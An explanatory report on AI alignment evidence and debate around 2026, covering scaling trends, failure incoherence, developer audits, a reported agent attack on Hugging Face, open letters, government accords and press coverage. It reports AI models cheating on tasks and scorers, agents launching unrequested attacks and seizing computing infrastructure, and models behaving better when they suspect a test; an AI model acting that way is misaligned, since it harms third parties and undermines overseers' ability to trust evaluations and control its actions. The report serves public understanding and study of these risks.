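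Much of the pattern turned out to be temporary. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google ran the same 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. As model size increased, performance kept falling on only four tasks, while on six others it fell and then recovered. Their explanation was that many of the tasks contain an easier, distracting task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can tell which one they are supposed to do.

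So a downward trend among small models was a poor guide to larger ones, and upward trends may mislead too. A more capable model worked out what the question meant, but that kind of improvement won't help with a model that already understands the request and cheats anyway, as o3 did.

### Consistent errors and random ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, asks how capable models fail instead of how often. A model with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake every time, while a muddled one should make different mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and used a standard formula from statistics:

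average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers defined a model's incoherence as variance divided by total error. Here are two invented models answering a question four times, where the correct answer is 20:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
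| Answers | 24, 24, 28, 28 | 18, 18, 24, 24 |
| Average answer | 26 | 21 |
| Bias² | 36 | 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 9 |
| Average squared error | 40 | 10 |
| Incoherence | 10% | 90% |

The larger model is much more accurate, but nearly all of its remaining error is random.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became, on every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more consistent, and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

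That would partly reassure people who fear a machine with a plan. But incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while the total error falls, as in the table. It is also a poor measure of severity, since a rare consistent error can do more damage than many random ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also do not fit the prediction well. Hundreds of them worked for days to understand the scorer better, and the length of the task gave them time to organise.

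The most recent direct comparison is the AI Security Institute's simulated test. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cybersecurity filters off, completed attacks outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covered only these two models.

The rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. The observed rates could have arisen if both models had tried in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than Sol, only better at it. A victim's software is corrupted either way, but the difference matters when judging whether alignment is getting worse.

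### Signs of improvement

In developers' own tests, more capable systems have mostly failed less. Anthropic publishes a system card for each model it releases. This report on the model's abilities and behaviour now includes an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model plays the part of users and sets up awkward situations, such as a chance to deceive someone or help with a crime, and another scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. Anthropic's newer models have generally behaved better in these audits than their predecessors.

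An audit like this can cover far more situations than people could check by hand, but the model may notice that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, said in about 13% of the audit's transcripts that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Good scores therefore partly reflect how a model behaves when it suspects a test.

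A well-behaved model can be more dangerous than a badly behaved one. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned by almost every available measure, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk so far. People give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, so its rare failures do more harm.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a different kind of progress, with AI systems acting as automated researchers and mitigating ten target failures. This matters because many plans for aligning very capable systems depend on AI doing much of the research. However, the result is better evidence about known problems than about unknown ones, because nobody can target a failure before finding it.

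The direction of the evidence depends noticeably on who did the measuring:

| Behaviour | Who measured it | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on software tasks | METR | Worse: more in Sol than in any other public model tested the same way |
| Unrequested attacks in a simulation | AI Security Institute | Worse: more in Astra than in Sol |
| Sycophancy | OpenAI and Anthropic, each on its own models | Better |
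| Misbehaviour in automated audits | Anthropic, on its own models | Better |

Developers have an interest in reporting progress, while outside evaluators look for dangerous behaviour and publish when they find it. The two groups also tested different things. METR and the AI Security Institute studied agents with tools and a task to complete, while the sycophancy tests and much of the auditing examined how a model behaves toward the person it is talking to. Models could well be becoming better behaved in conversation and worse behaved as agents. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, training on human feedback improved one model's behaviour in casual conversation but not in complex tasks.

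### Solvable, unsolved or normal

Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic and earlier co-led a similar team at OpenAI, took the optimistic side in a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. He pointed to falling rates of misbehaviour in audits of successive models. He also thinks the task is smaller than it looks, because people only have to build a system that is about as good at alignment research as they are and trustworthy enough to take over the work of aligning a superintelligence.

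His colleague Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* two months earlier. Hubinger agrees that current models behave fairly well, but argues that the difficult part has not begun. People can still understand and check most of what a model does, but he expects that to change. He also worries that training agents on long tasks in realistic surroundings may reward them for gathering resources and influence, because doing so helps with almost any such task.

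Hubinger and Leike both work for the company that produced much of the evidence, and they disagree mainly about how far it extends. The July attack gives Hubinger some support, since OpenAI had rewarded its agents during training for breaking into things. But the agents described what they were doing in plain language that investigators could read, so the attack does not quite match the case he fears. Leike's plan needs an automated researcher whose work people can trust. The investigators found that Sol made errors and tended to side with the agents it read about, which suggests that this is not yet a safe assumption.

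Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the framing of this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes because organisations adapt slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to control. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones.

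They also doubt that developers can build safety into the model alone, since the same email can be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it. They would put more effort into defences around the model, such as limited permissions, monitoring and the security that companies already use against human attackers.

The events of 2026 mostly support their view of defences, since tighter permissions would probably have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents wanted. The events give less support to their argument from slow adoption. OpenAI was still testing the research model that led the attack. No customer had adopted it, and nobody had decided to trust it with anything important.

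## How a specialist phrase became a public concern

Ten years before Leike and Hubinger disagreed in public about how hard alignment is, few AI researchers had an opinion on it. Brian Christian told Wiblin and Harris that when people at the 2016 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, said they worked on safety, others were puzzled. By late 2017, he said, the conference had a day-long workshop on the subject, and working on safety had become normal. This is one person's recollection, and he was writing a hopeful book about the field at the time, but later estimates also show growth.

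In a count for the LessWrong forum, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The count is probably too low, since some academics do relevant work without calling it safety. Even twice that number would have been small for a subject that world leaders were by then discussing.

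### What the open letters asked for

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the first well-known open letter on AI, along with a list of research priorities. The letter called only for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, which attracted the press, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

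In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute published a second, much more demanding letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused. The letter warned about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation, so it is hard to tell which of these worried any particular signatory.

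The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easier because it didn't commit them to any particular action. In November, nine years after Russell and MIRI began using the word "alignment" in public, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

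In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

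A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke publicly about risks. They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

### The call to slow down in 2026

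By June 2026, AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown so that safety and alignment "can keep pace", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter was mainly about AI systems that do AI research, which could make progress much faster than people can follow.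 The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling that pace.

The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Their request was smaller than the one in 2023, but it could restrict their own work.

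Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. Amodei, who had helped to describe OpenAI's circling boat ten years earlier, said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the July attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by infecting its computers. This forecast covers only what a swarm could do, so it may be hard to tell afterwards whether he was right.

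He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models in an extra year or two. His reasoning fits the case of reward hacking in coding models, which researchers could not study in detail until the models were good enough to do it. But waiting leaves less time for research, because a developer who slows down only after seeing dangerous behaviour has to learn from it quickly.

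Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

The order makes sense if the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2 instead of 3. A penalty of 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice. If its rival slowed down, a company would get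 3 by slowing down too and only 1 by racing. If its rival raced, it would get 0 by slowing down and −1 by racing. The penalty works only if somebody can tell who is racing, which the evaluators could do.

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He had a point, since OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some work that summer without waiting for an agreement. But those pauses were short or partial, and a company that stopped for a year would risk much more.

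Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was already working with embedded evaluators in November. He now wanted legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

### What governments did

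The United Nations had by then created its own scientific panel of 40 experts from all regions. In its preliminary report in July, the panel warned that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that Maria Ressa, a co-chair, told reporters that "control is not guaranteed" and that the panel included only findings with broad scientific agreement.

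In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject with a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It quotes the panel's other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who said that all three conditions researchers had long warned about were present in July. The agents had a goal people did not intend, they were able to pursue it, and their surroundings left them free to do so. The brief's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they do.

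*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews methods used in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. It does not predict a disaster, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and makes no recommendations.

Some politicians did make recommendations, though presidents and prime ministers disagreed widely in 2026. Near one end of the range, Finland's Alexander Stubb and Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre called in September for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them, Hindustan Times reported. In the United States, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

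Trump rejected a slowdown, calling the warnings "a hoax" and arguing that the country that wins the AI race wins everything. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He also saw little reason to cooperate with China while the United States was ahead, although the two governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

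On the same day, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Companies monitor their models and try to prevent unintended hacking, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

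The accord is not a law, and it requires no common testing method or auditor, so each company can choose both. It could still be useful, because outside auditors may find faults that a company's own tests miss, as happened with the coding models. But it does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that races ahead faces no penalty.

### What people worry about

Opinion polls often combine worry about AI acting against instructions with other worries about AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned half could include people worried about a teenager's homework as well as people worried about extinction.

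Polls that ask more specific questions also find widespread concern. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", and 77% about its use to cause political chaos. The second concern is about misuse, where the AI may be doing exactly what its users want.

In April 2023, YouGov asked a question that came closer to measuring the worry about control. It asked American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of those polled, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. But the question didn't specify how AI might do this, so some respondents may have been concerned about, for example, a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The answers also don't show how likely people thought this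 outcome was, because a person can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

The three polls used different questions in different years, so comparing their percentages is not a sound way to rank these worries. All three also came before the July attack, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind.

Experts and the public don't necessarily worry about the same things. In two 2024 Pew surveys, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of AI experts. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, researchers, executives and Nobel laureates signed "We Must Act Now", warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). AI systems could cause that kind of upheaval even if they followed every instruction, and perhaps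 more easily than if they did not.

### "Alignment", "rogue" and "loss of control" in the press

Newspapers and broadcasters sometimes made the events of 2026 sound more drastic than they were. A CNN report on the letter "Pacing the Frontier", carried by the television station 6abc, was headlined *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was more accurate, noting that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause.

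Other reports made the July attack sound milder. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described an agent "deployed in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called the attack an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment". Hugging Face was the victim and had not agreed to take part. The mistake may have come from Amodei's phrase "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which someone unfamiliar with the attack could easily misread.

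The press usually uses "alignment" broadly. An opinion article in Common Dreams describes misaligned AI as "not aligned with human values and goals". Paul Christiano's narrower definition covers only what the operator wants, but OpenAI's agents count as misaligned under both, so a reader of the news could easily miss the difference. The difference matters more for the White House accord, which expects companies to monitor their models' alignment. A company that measured only obedience would be checking less than one that also measured harm to other people.

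The same article quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who wrote that AIs "are not 'going rogue;' they are trying to succeed any way they can". His wording fits the investigators' findings better than "rogue", but is no more reassuring. The state lawmakers used "going rogue" to describe models that researchers cannot reliably control, whatever the models' motives.

"Loss of control" has the widest range of meanings. The UN panel keeps to the usual definition, but Hindustan Times also includes gradual drift in a system's performance and weakening supervision. It reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The centre runs the Loss of Control Observatory, whose cases include the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. A reader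 who has just seen the phrase in an article about human extinction could think the 11 incidents a day are far worse than cases like this.

Stuart Russell used the phrase more carefully at the newspaper's conference in November. He said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His example, OpenAI's agents taking over part of the company's computing infrastructure, fits the panel's definition.

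### Does talk of catastrophe distract people or serve the companies?

Many critics suspect the companies benefit from these warnings. Sacks called Amodei's proposal a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a reading of the essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

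Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the leading companies would keep their lead.

Trump argued nearly the opposite, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Whether Trump or Sacks is closer to the truth depends on the rule. A large company can afford an expensive audit more easily than a new one can, but a limit on the most capable systems would restrict the leading companies first.

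A company's financial interest in a warning is a reason to check it against other sources, and in this case there are some. Bengio and Russell, who did not run AI companies, had warned about loss of control, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack as outside organizations. Anthropic's plan to sell shares does not weaken their evidence.

The complaint about distraction is older. After the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the audit of face-classification products, published a reply with Emily Bender and two other researchers. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and to take responsibility for the results.

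Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe increased participants' worry about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

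This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It doesn't test whether a parliament's time or a foundation's money is fixed, and a few headlines may have different effects from years of news coverage.

Political events in 2026 provide mixed evidence on that question. The UN panel's preliminary report covered deaths linked to sycophantic chatbots as well as loss of control, and American states sued OpenAI over its chatbot while politicians were discussing runaway agents. But the White House accord, as Business Standard describes it, focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. None of the duties described there concerns biased decisions, flattering chatbots or lost jobs. Trump's general opposition to regulation may explain those omissions better than fear of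 catastrophe does.
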